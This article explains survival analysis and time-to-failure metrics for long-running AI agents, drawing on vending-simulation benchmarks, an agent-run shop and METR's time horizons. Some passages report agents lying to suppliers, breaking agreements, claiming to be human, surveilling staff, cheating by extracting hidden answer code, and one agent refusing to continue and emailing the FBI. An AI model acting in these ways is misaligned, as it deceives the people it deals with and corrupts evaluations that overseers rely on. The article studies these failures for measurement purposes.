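# Survival analysis and time-to-failure metrics for long-running AI agents

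## Runs, survival curves and hazard rates

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. According to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, reliability theory developed apart from mainstream statistics, mainly to help nineteenth-century marine and life insurers set profitable rates. Engineers use the same methods for pumps and microchips, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can work for hours or days without a person directing each step.

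The question is whether an agent that has worked for thirty hours without trouble is more likely to fail in the next hour than it was in its first, less likely, or just as likely. If the risk rises with age, an operator has a reason to stop old runs and start new ones. If it falls, an old run is worth more than a new one. If it stays level, age gives no reason to prefer either.

### What a run is

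A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when surrounding software, called the scaffold, lets it call tools (such as a web browser, a command line or a database) and feeds the results back to it in a loop. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, treats an agent as the model plus the scaffold, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent and may fail at a different rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of model and tool calls in advance. The model in an agent directs its own process and chooses its own tools, so nobody knows beforehand how many steps the work will take.

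A run is one continuous attempt or period of operation by an agent, from its start until it fails, finishes or hits a cut-off. A coding agent repairing a bug might read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit again, and each turn of that loop is a step. Anthropic calls the complete record of an attempt its transcript and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a transcript can end with a message that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

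At each step, the model receives a text input called the context. According to Anthropic, this includes system instructions, tools, external data and the message history. An agent running in a loop keeps producing material that may be relevant to its next step, so either the context grows or the scaffold has to select and shorten what goes into it.

An agent is an unusual subject for survival analysis because the model in a typical agent does not change during a run, whereas a pump's metal wears out with use. Thirty hours in, the model has the same weights as at the start, but it is reading different text and acting in an environment that its earlier actions have altered. If a particular run becomes riskier or safer with age, the cause must be the text, the environment, or the work itself, which may get harder or easier.

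### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

A single success rate doesn't show when failures happen. Suppose two agents, A and B, each attempt 100 ten-hour runs and succeed in 60. All of A's failures come in the first hour, perhaps because it misreads the instructions or cannot get its tools to work, while all of B's come in the tenth. A's failures waste at most 40 hours of work, and any run that lasts beyond the first hour will succeed. B's failures waste at least 360 hours, and a run that has gone well for nine hours still has a 40% chance of failing. NIST draws a similar contrast for manufactured goods, describing quality as a snapshot at the start of a product's life and reliability as a motion picture of its day-by-day operation.

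The survival function supplies the motion picture. Let T be the time at which a run fails. Then

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

is the probability that the run has not failed by time t. It begins at 1 (leaving aside runs that are broken from the outset) and can never go up, since a run has to get through thirty hours before it can get through forty.

The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among the runs that have survived until t. Say that 200 runs start, 80 are still going after twenty hours, and 8 of those fail during the next hour. The hazard at that age is about 8/80, or 0.1 per hour. The 120 runs that failed earlier play no part in it, and dividing by the original 200 would give the wrong quantity. In symbols, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* writes it,

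h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)],

where F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the probability of failure by time t and f(t) is the density of failure times. NIST compares the hazard to the reading on a car's speedometer: a rate at one instant, which may be different at the next. Because it is a rate and not a probability, it can exceed 1. A hazard of 3 per hour just means that runs are failing fast, on average within twenty minutes if it stays at that level.

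Adding up the hazard from the start of the run to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and this leads back to the survival function:

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

To see why, cut the time up to t into very short slices. The chance of surviving a slice of length d is about 1 − h·d, which for a tiny d is almost exactly exp(−h·d). Surviving to t means surviving every slice, so the chances multiply, and the h·d terms in the exponents add up to the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 corresponds to a survival probability of 50%, and a cumulative hazard of 1 to 37%. You can therefore calculate the whole survival curve from the hazard at all ages, and vice versa.

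Since agents act in steps, some researchers count steps instead of hours. The hazard at step t is then the probability that the event occurs at step t, given that it has not occurred by step t − 1. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this form for an agent's first "claim", the move that ends an episode. It treats episodes that reach the twenty-step limit without a claim as right-censored, meaning it is known only that no claim had occurred by then. The probability of surviving n steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step after reaching it. With a hazard of 1% at every step, half of all runs survive 69 steps and 37% survive 100.

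*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds up a run's survival in the same way and defines the hazard at each step as an average over all histories that survive to that step. At hour 30, one run may have a wrong assumption in its context while another has no errors, and h(30) averages over both. Runs that are more prone to failure tend to fail earlier, which can change the mix of surviving runs. These unobserved differences in proneness to failure, called frailty, can therefore lower the average hazard even when no single run becomes safer.

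### Three curves

Analyses of agents mostly rely on three families of survival curve, which differ in what they allow the hazard to do.

The exponential curve is the simplest:

S(t) = exp(−λt).

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, λ, and NIST notes that no other distribution has a constant failure rate. Its half-life, the time in which half of the surviving runs fail, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a half-life for each agent and compared it to that of a radioactive isotope, in that it is both the median lifespan of a new run and the median remaining lifespan of a run of any age. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. Doubling the time squares the probability of survival, so a run with a 50% chance of lasting ten hours has a 25% chance of lasting twenty.

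The Weibull curve adds one parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s is the time by which 63% of runs have failed, whatever the value of k. The hazard is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1). Some authors write κ for k. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, as happens when faulty units fail early and leave the sound ones behind. It is constant if k = 1, which gives the exponential curve, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for parts that wear. NIST gives the example of automotive fuel pumps with a shape of k = 1.5 and a scale of s = 8,000 hours of use. At 800 hours a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, about 48% of the surviving pumps fail in the next five years.

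The log-logistic curve has the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time at which survival is 50%, while h(t) is still the hazard. The slope β sets how steeply the survival curve drops around that time. If β is 1 or less, the hazard falls from the beginning. If β is above 1, the hazard rises to a peak and then falls. It eventually falls because it equals β(1 − S(t))/t, which is close to β/t once most runs have failed, and β/t shrinks as t grows. An analyst who fits a log-logistic curve therefore assumes, regardless of the data, that the hazard eventually falls.

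METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fits a curve of this type to agents' success on tasks, and its 50% time horizon is the fitted value of h. But in METR's fit, t is the time a human needs for a task, and the points along the curve come from different tasks. Zhao points out that such data never contain the same task at two lengths, so using the curve to describe how the risk of failure changes during a run requires a further assumption.

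### A run that has lasted thirty hours

For a run already under way, the useful quantity is conditional survival, the probability that the run lasts u more hours given that it has survived t hours. This equals S(t + u)/S(t).

If the hazard is constant and the half-life is ten hours, 12.5% of runs reach hour thirty (three half-lives) and 6.25% reach hour forty. A run that has reached hour thirty therefore has a 6.25/12.5, or 50%, chance of lasting ten more hours, the same as it had at the start. The 6.25% figure is the chance that a run that has not yet started will reach hour forty.

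The answer changes considerably if the hazard has a different shape. The curves in the table all have a median life of ten hours, so a new run has a 50% chance of lasting ten hours under each. The figures follow directly from the formulas.

| Curve | Hazard | Runs that reach hour 30 | Chance of 10 more hours at hour 30 | Median remaining life at hour 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | falls | 30% | 83% | 44.6 hours |
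| Log-logistic, β = 1 | falls | 25% | 80% | 40 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 2 | rises until hour 10, then falls | 10% | 59% | 13.6 hours |
| Exponential | constant | 12.5% | 50% | 10 hours |
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | rises | 2.7% | 14% | 3.7 hours |

Half the runs in every row are still alive at ten hours, so an evaluation that recorded only that share could not distinguish a run with two days left from one with less than four hours left. A rising hazard, as in the bottom row, may also be hard to observe at high ages because hardly any runs last that long.

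The last column gives medians, the time in which half of the runs still going at hour thirty will fail. Mean remaining life, the average time left, is usually different from the median. Under the exponential curve it is 1/λ at every age, here 14.4 hours. This is longer than the median because a few very long runs pull the average up, and only 37% of runs last as long as the mean. For the log-logistic curve with β = 1, the mean is infinite, although half of all new runs fail within ten hours. A "mean time to failure" can therefore be misleading when used to plan work.

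How much an agent gains from a lower hazard also depends on the hazard's shape. If the survival curve is exponential, dividing the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens the time horizon at every success rate by that same factor, but this is not true in general. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord writes that it holds for any survival curve, because the change stretches the curve sideways. But halving the hazard at every age halves H(t), which replaces S(t) by its square root. For the Weibull curve with k = 0.5, this raises the median from 10 hours to 40; with k = 1.5, it raises it only to about 16. To stretch a curve sideways by a factor c, the new hazard at time t has to be h(t/c)/c, which is lower and also changes more slowly over time. NIST gives this relation for products that fail by the same process at a different speed.

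### A falling curve is not a rising hazard

Survival curves fall even when agents become less likely to fail the longer they run, so having fewer surviving runs at forty hours than at thirty doesn't show that risk has gone up. A falling number of failures doesn't show that risk has gone down either. If 1,000 runs have a constant hazard rate and a ten-hour half-life, about 500 fail in the first ten hours, 250 in the next ten and 125 in the ten after that. The number of failures falls only because fewer runs are left.

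The hazard rate is how steeply the survival curve drops relative to its current height. This equals the downward slope of ln S(t), so it is easy to see when survival is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means a constant hazard, a line that flattens out means a falling hazard, and a line that bends further downwards means a rising hazard.

Survival curves are easy to misread on an ordinary scale. In the table, the Weibull curve with the falling hazard looks far worse at first, with 20% of runs lost in the first hour against 2% for the curve with the rising hazard. The curves cross at ten hours, and by hour thirty the agent with the falling hazard has eleven times as many runs still working.

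## What counts as a failure in an open-ended role

Every quantity in survival analysis depends on T, the time at which a run fails, so the analyst first has to define failure. This is fairly easy for a bounded task such as repairing a bug, because the agent stops and the tests either pass or fail. Managing a shop has no such endpoint, so the analyst has to choose which event counts as failure. A successful run continues until observation ends, which makes every success right-censored.

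Five events could plausibly count as failure: the agent makes its first error, stops producing useful output, breaches a limit, becomes insolvent or is shut down, or needs a human to rescue it. These events can happen months apart in a single run, and some may never happen.

### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email and directs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Each of these tasks is simple, so the difficulty is in continuing to do them.

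A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and recorded the day sales stopped and the final net worth, which is all cash plus unsold stock at wholesale price.

| Model | Mean days until sales stop | Mean final net worth | Lowest final net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | $2,218 | $476 |
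| o3-mini | 86 | $907 | $369 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | $572 | $476 |

These models were current in early 2025 and are now several generations old, but the figures still show how much the choice of failure event matters. GPT-4o kept selling for 30 days longer than Gemini 1.5 Pro but finished with about $260 less. Gemini 1.5 Flash ended with more than its starting money on average, although four of its five runs failed within a few days without selling anything.

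One person also played the game for five hours and was still selling when the session ended on day 67. Backlund and Petersson record this as 67 "days until sales stop", next to GPT-4o's 65. GPT-4o's sales did stop, about halfway through its runs. The person's 67 is a right-censored time, and the true figure could be far higher.

### Why bankruptcy comes late

An agent that does nothing from the first day can pay a $2 daily fee out of $500 for 250 days, and goes bankrupt on about day 260. The longest-lasting model in the study, o3-mini, only reached day 222. A run that stops trading with C dollars in cash goes bankrupt about C/2 + 10 days later, so the date of bankruptcy depends heavily on how much cash the agent had when it broke down.

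In Backlund and Petersson's tests of GPT-4o mini, every run with a $5 daily fee ended before day 100. Without a fee, the agent could not go bankrupt by failing to pay it, but it sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. An analyst who counted only bankruptcy as failure would have wrongly concluded that removing the fee prevented failure.

Insolvency also depends on cash, and an agent can be short of cash while it owns plenty of stock. Net worth rose in seven of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, but only one of the ten finished with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when it should have restocked the machine from its own storage.

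### One run, five dates

The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run covered about 18 simulated days and went wrong when the agent ordered a restock before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gives an expected arrival date, and agents in the study often assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, though they might come later in the day. In this run, the second agent reported errors because it had nothing to put in the machine, a problem that waiting would have solved.

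The agent instead treated the errors as a system failure. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing, partly because it wrongly thought that ten days without sales meant failure. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. At message 359 the agent emailed the FBI to report the charges as a cybercrime, and at message 391 it refused to continue. The run continued until message 1,076.

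If failure means the first error, this run failed when the agent misread the delivery. That date is sensible here because everything else followed from the misreading, but most errors lead to nothing. At a rate of one error per thousand messages, only 14% of runs would get through 2,000 messages without one. Andon Labs also operates a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, which survived two mistakes by its manager, an agent named Luna. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom and then listed them for sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). By August, Luna had also forgotten a staff policy that it wrote itself, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

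Loss of useful output is closer to what an operator cares about. The vending agent never stocked its machine, so by this definition the run failed on day zero. But it is hard to decide what output is useful. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player (473 on average, against 344) but set its prices too low and ended up with less money. If output were measured by the number of items leaving the machine, an agent that gave everything away would be rated highly productive until its stock ran out.

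The run failed at message 359 under a rule against sending accusations to outside authorities. Such rules can catch harm that profit doesn't measure. In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines, and Claude Opus 5 earned the most. It also broke 11 agreements with its competitors and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It would therefore count as a failure under a rule against deception. Luna might also count as one, because the AI-generated summary of an April 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements and surveillance of employees. But an agent may sit idle for a month without breaking any such rule.

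The vending run never became insolvent. No Claude 3.5 Sonnet run finished with less than $476, so this one had lost at most $24 when it ended.

Human rescue can be dated only if a human is there to provide it. The agent started looking for help around message 190, but the support team it tried to reach did not exist. In real deployments, rescue is hard to separate from ordinary assistance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines whose agents could ask company staff to restock goods or help with orders for a fee. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the agent Luna, describes reporting a broken checkout tool to its human "Board", which is arguably what a good manager would do. Quiet corrections by staff are harder to count, because a log of interventions would not include an instruction that a clerk ignored. According to Slashdot's *A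 Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays reporting by SFGate and *IEEE Spectrum*, a clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores Luna's instructions so as not to leave the sales floor unattended, and described the job as "almost like I'm running the store".

### Whether runs still collapse

In the 2025 study, each model stopped making sales, on average, before the run ended. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when sales stopped and when the agent's memory filled up. Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a new version that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

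Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) rated that model "much worse" on the test than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the July competition, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent almost certainly had to trade for much of the year to earn that much, but an average balance does not show whether some runs still collapse. Five runs that end with $8,000 each have the same average as four that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing, but these are very different results for survival analysis.

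At least one real shop has failed outright. Slashdot reports that a vending machine for which Andon Labs had supplied the hardware and software went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Another machine, at Anthropic's San Francisco office, seems to have improved. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let customers talk it into steep discounts. Petersson, who as the founder has an interest in reporting success, told Fortune (2026) that six months later the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring".

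Andon Market has neither collapsed nor succeeded. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. In late April, The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening. By September, five months after the shop opened, Slashdot reported that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. At that average rate, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months. The run would therefore fail in the spring of 2027 if failure means insolvency, but it had already failed in April 2026 if failure means the first error.

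### When cheating counts as failure

Whether an attempt succeeded or failed can be disputed in bounded tasks too, and METR's time horizons depend on how it scores each attempt. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

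| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same model, tasks and attempts give three estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of them robust, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

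Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. It can also bias the estimate. If an agent cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve honestly, discarding those attempts removes mostly failures and makes the agent look better than it is. An analyst who drops shop runs in which the agent broke a rule faces the same problem.

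All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several human reviewers decide the score. An undetected cheating attempt counts as a success in all three figures.

### When a failure begins and when someone notices

In the worst o3-mini run of Vending-Bench, the agent misread a delivery, tried to find someone who could fix the problem, and later began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was responding would have missed the failure, because the agent kept announcing that it was moving on to the next day. Only tool calls advance the simulated clock, so presumably time stopped, no fees came due, and the bankruptcy rule could not end the run.

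An agent's account of its own performance is a poor substitute for monitoring. One Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its initial balance. Luna, by contrast, was too optimistic. It told The New York Times that its mix of technology and warmth was "resonating", but the same article reported the $13,000 loss.

The delay between a failure's onset and its detection can distort the apparent hazard. Suppose runs fail at a constant rate with a half-life of ten days, and the operator always notices five days late. If the analyst records the date of detection, no run appears to fail in the first five days, and half appear to have failed by day 15. The hazard seems to start at zero and then jump, which could be mistaken for evidence that agents become riskier with age. If the operator instead audits runs once a week, the analyst knows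 only that each failure occurred between two audits. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and the analyst should record the dates of both audits.

An operator can date a failure from its onset only in hindsight, because nobody knows on the day of the last sale that no more will follow. During a run, the operator has to wait for some period without sales before declaring a failure, and a short wait produces false alarms. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared at message 245 that its business had failed, then noticed the date on a delivery email at message 1,081, restocked the machine and made some sales. An operator who gave up after 500 unproductive messages would have shut down the run before it recovered and recorded a final failure.

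### What a definition has to state

A usable definition specifies an event that two people with the same records would date identically. For example, a vending agent's run could count as failed on the day of its last sale if at least 14 simulated days then pass without another, and on day zero if it makes no sale in its first 14 days. The analyst determines this from the sales ledger, regardless of what the agent writes about its business. The failure time is when the failure began, and the analyst records the date of detection separately. If the run reaches its message limit before the 14 days are up, the analyst treats it as right-censored at the last sale.

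Those 14 days never pass if the agent stops making tool calls and the simulated clock stands still, so the definition needs a second limit in messages. It also has to state:

- whether a run that starts selling again has failed once and recovered, or never failed
- which human help is routine (restocking, say) and which ends the run (telling the agent that it has misread a delivery)
- whether outside causes count, such as customers who set out to trick the agent or an outage at the company that hosts the model
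- how to score sales that the agent made by breaking a rule, and who decides that it broke one

The analyst should settle these points before seeing the results. Some choices, such as 14 days rather than 30, will still be arbitrary. For those, the analyst can publish the estimate under each alternative, as METR did with cheating.

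## Which clock to use: steps, tokens, simulated days or hours

The measured length of a run depends on the clock, even when people agree on the event that ended it. In Backlund and Petersson's vending simulation, the longest o3-mini run lasted twelve times as many simulated days as the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run but fewer than twice as many messages, because the Sonnet run averaged about 60 messages per simulated day and the o3-mini run averaged at most nine.

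### What each clock tracks

| Clock | Causes of failure it tracks | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or messages | Wrong decisions, since every step is another chance to make one | Developers comparing models or scaffolds |
| Tokens | A growing context, and information lost when the scaffold shortens it | Developers working on memory, and whoever pays for the model |
| Simulated days | Events in the simulated world, such as fees and deliveries | Designers of simulations |
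| Wall-clock hours | Outages, expired logins, changes that other people make to files or websites | Operators planning checks and restarts |
| Human working time | The difficulty of the task | Managers deciding which tasks to hand over |

Steps are the easiest unit to count but the hardest to compare. According to *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on elements of computer interfaces, one step in the Browser-Use framework can contain up to four actions. Most steps also have no effect outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything external. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The mistaken message was therefore one of 98 actions but one of only two external changes. An operator mainly concerned with harm may prefer to count external changes.

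Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, need to be counted both as a running total and as the length of the context at each step. Most Vending-Bench runs consumed about 25 million tokens, and *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average of 27.2 million per attempt on long software tasks. But the vending agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step, so its context stopped growing early in the run while the total kept rising. If long contexts cause failures, the relevant number is the context length at each step, since the running total mostly measures cost.

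A simulated day can take very little real time. A Vending-Bench run typically took five to ten real hours, so an agent might complete a hundred simulated days without facing an overnight outage. The number of simulated days it survives is therefore weak evidence about risks that depend on real time.

### Converting a hazard from one clock to another

Let u(t) be the number of messages an agent has sent by simulated day t. A run that has survived t days has also survived u(t) messages, so the cumulative hazard has to be the same on both clocks:

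H_day(t) = H_message(u(t)).

The hazard is the rate at which the cumulative hazard grows. Differentiating both sides gives

h_day(t) = h_message(u(t)) × du/dt.

The last term is the agent's pace in messages per day. Multiplying failures per message by messages per day gives failures per day. The same formula converts between any two clocks that keep moving forward.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.001 failures per message. At 40 messages per simulated day, its hazard is 0.04 per day. If it slows to 10 messages a day, the hazard drops to 0.01. The agent seems four times safer, though each message is as risky as before. If each message does the same amount of work, the operator has gained nothing, because the agent also does a quarter as much work per day.

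This can mislead someone who fits a curve to the dates of failure. Suppose the agent keeps up the faster pace for 25 days and the slower one for the next 100. It sends 1,000 messages in each period, so 37% of runs survive to day 25 and 14% to day 125. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape k of about 0.43, which means the hazard falls steeply over time. If time is measured in messages instead, k is exactly 1, which means the hazard is constant.

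If the number of messages sent by day t grows in proportion to t^a, a Weibull distribution with shape k when time is measured in messages has shape k × a when it is measured in days. A published value of k therefore means little unless the paper also states which clock it used.

The formula applies to each run separately, and runs often differ in pace. If half of all runs send 40 messages a day and half send 10, all with the same hazard of 0.001 per message, the average hazard starts at 0.025 per day. By day 50, 14% of the fast runs and 61% of the slow ones survive, so the average has fallen to about 0.015 per day. As with frailty, the average falls only because slow runs make up a growing share of the survivors.

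### When the pace changes during a run

Agents that operate a computer through its screen slow down as a task goes on. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two such agents on 39 tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Each prompt included the history of all previous steps, so the model had more text to process each time.

If an agent has a constant hazard per step and its steps lengthen from 20 seconds to 60, it goes from 180 steps an hour to 60, and its hazard per hour falls by two-thirds. But if outages at the company hosting the model arrive at a constant rate per hour, their hazard per step triples, because each step lasts three times as long.

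On the token clock, the effect is larger. If every step adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it, the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of steps. A constant hazard per processed token would then look like a Weibull hazard with k = 2 per step, which rises in a straight line. (Scaffolds that trim the context, as in Vending-Bench, don't produce this pattern.)

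A slower pace can also be a symptom of failure. Backlund and Petersson noticed that o3-mini went through long periods of minimal tool use, which coincided with a drop in its net worth around day 150. An agent that only waits for the next morning makes few wrong decisions per day, so counting errors per day would make it look safest when it had stopped doing its job.

### Caps change what the clock shows

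Vending-Bench limited the number of messages per run, so models that used more messages per day got through fewer simulated days. Daily tool use fell over time, and for the main models it was much lower after about day 120. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline to the shrinking number of runs still going, rather than to agents becoming less active.

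The 2,000-message cap also keeps busy runs out of the later days of any chart by day, because a run can reach day 150 only if it averages about 13 messages a day or fewer. On the message clock, every run that reaches the cap is the same age when observation stops. For this benchmark, it makes sense to estimate the hazard per message and then convert it to days.

Vending-Bench 2 instead fixes the length at one simulated year. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders said that models now "survive the full year all the time". According to a slide published by AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. Over a simulated year, 2,000 turns is between five and six per day. With the length fixed in days, a busy agent has more chances to make a mistake than an idle one, so a comparison of failures per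 run would favour the idle agent.

Limits in hours can change the agent's behaviour too. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks, gave six models various time limits. Every model scored higher with more time, but the models used different shares of the time allowed, and their ranking changed with the limit. The limit could affect how well an agent did even if it never ran out of time. An analyst therefore can't safely cut the records of eight-hour runs at hour four and treat them as runs with a four-hour limit.

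### Human time measures the task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calculates the human time for each task in METR's horizons as the geometric mean of the durations of successful human attempts. The fit does not use the agent's own running time, so an agent that solves a task in three minutes contributes the same data point as one that takes three hours.

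METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A "16-hour horizon" therefore refers to 16 hours of human work, not 16 hours of unattended operation.

Different clocks can give very different durations in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, partly because turns also end when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. A more capable model may also finish the same work faster, so treating turn length as time to failure could make the better model appear to fail sooner.

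Human time also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. METR's horizons are therefore closer to the time a skilled newcomer would take than to the time an experienced employee would take.

METR's human times also have a censoring problem. In its January note, METR explains that it left out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It acknowledges that treating those attempts as right-censored would make its measured task lengths longer. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would add about another 25%.

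It isn't clear how long an open-ended role should count as in human time. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A year of running a vending machine falls between that case and a single year-long task. Most days bring the same short chores, but today's stock and cash depend on what the agent did last week.

### How long agents take compared with people

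METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete, but gives no exact times because these vary so much with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup. In other published comparisons, agents are sometimes faster than humans and sometimes slower.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on work such as data analysis and design, and restricted its main comparison to tasks that both completed. Epoch AI reports a much longer task from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, but cautions that data contamination may affect the results. *OSExpert* (2026) compared agents with human experts on complex tasks in desktop software.

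| Source | Work | Agent's time compared with a human's |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | Tasks from several occupations | 8.5 times faster |
| Epoch AI | Rebuilding gotree | 6 to 49 times faster, at 40 hours a week |
| *ComponentBench* | Operating interface elements | 3.7 to 21.5 times slower |
| *OSExpert* | Complex desktop tasks | 5 to 50 times slower |
| Abhyankar and colleagues | Changing line spacing in a document | At least 24 times slower |

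Much of the difference seems to come from how the agents work. Those in the first study mostly wrote programs, even for design tasks, while screen-based agents have to plan each click from a new screenshot. The first study's agents took 88.3% less time than people and 96.4% fewer actions, so each action took them about three times as long as it took a person.

METR's tasks mainly involve software, so the faster ratios are the better guide to its horizons. If an agent works 8.5 times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person 16 hours takes the agent just under two. By the change-of-clock formula, the agent's hazard per hour of running time would be 8.5 times its hazard per hour of human time. This conversion assumes that the agent works at a steady pace and, more questionably, that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

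According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, one MirrorCode run continued for 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600. That doesn't by itself show that the agent could do 19 days' worth of human work, because agents also take longer when they make mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of a task that requires twenty operations but grows to eighty through repeated failures. If an analyst plots success against the number of steps actually taken, long runs may do badly because errors made them long, and the plot could be mistaken for evidence that the risk of failure rises as a run goes on.

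### What to log

Researchers can later convert results from one clock to another only if the log records every clock at every step. Each entry needs the step number, the start and end times, the tokens read and written, the context length and, in a simulation, the simulated date. The log should also mark external changes, context resets and time spent waiting for people or slow tools. For each run, the operator should record the model, scaffold, hosting company, all limits, and which limit, if any, ended the run.

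The timer should be outside the agent's control. *AgentTime* (2026), which studied whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, kept its timer outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent worked. The agent could check the time but could not see or alter the recorded duration. The study also removed the benchmarks' time caps so that only the agent decided when to stop.

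Human times have to be measured separately, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that few benchmarks report them. Where human times are available, the log should record who the people were, how many tried, and how long the unsuccessful attempts lasted.

If every run keeps the same pace, all the clocks advance together, and researchers can't tell from even a complete log which one failures depend on. To separate the clocks, they have to vary the pace, for instance by doubling the simulated time that each tool call takes in a vending simulation. If failures depend on the number of decisions, they should occur after about as many messages as before, but twice as many simulated days. If they depend on deliveries and fees, they should occur after about as many simulated days as before, but half as many messages.

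## Estimating time to failure from few and unfinished runs

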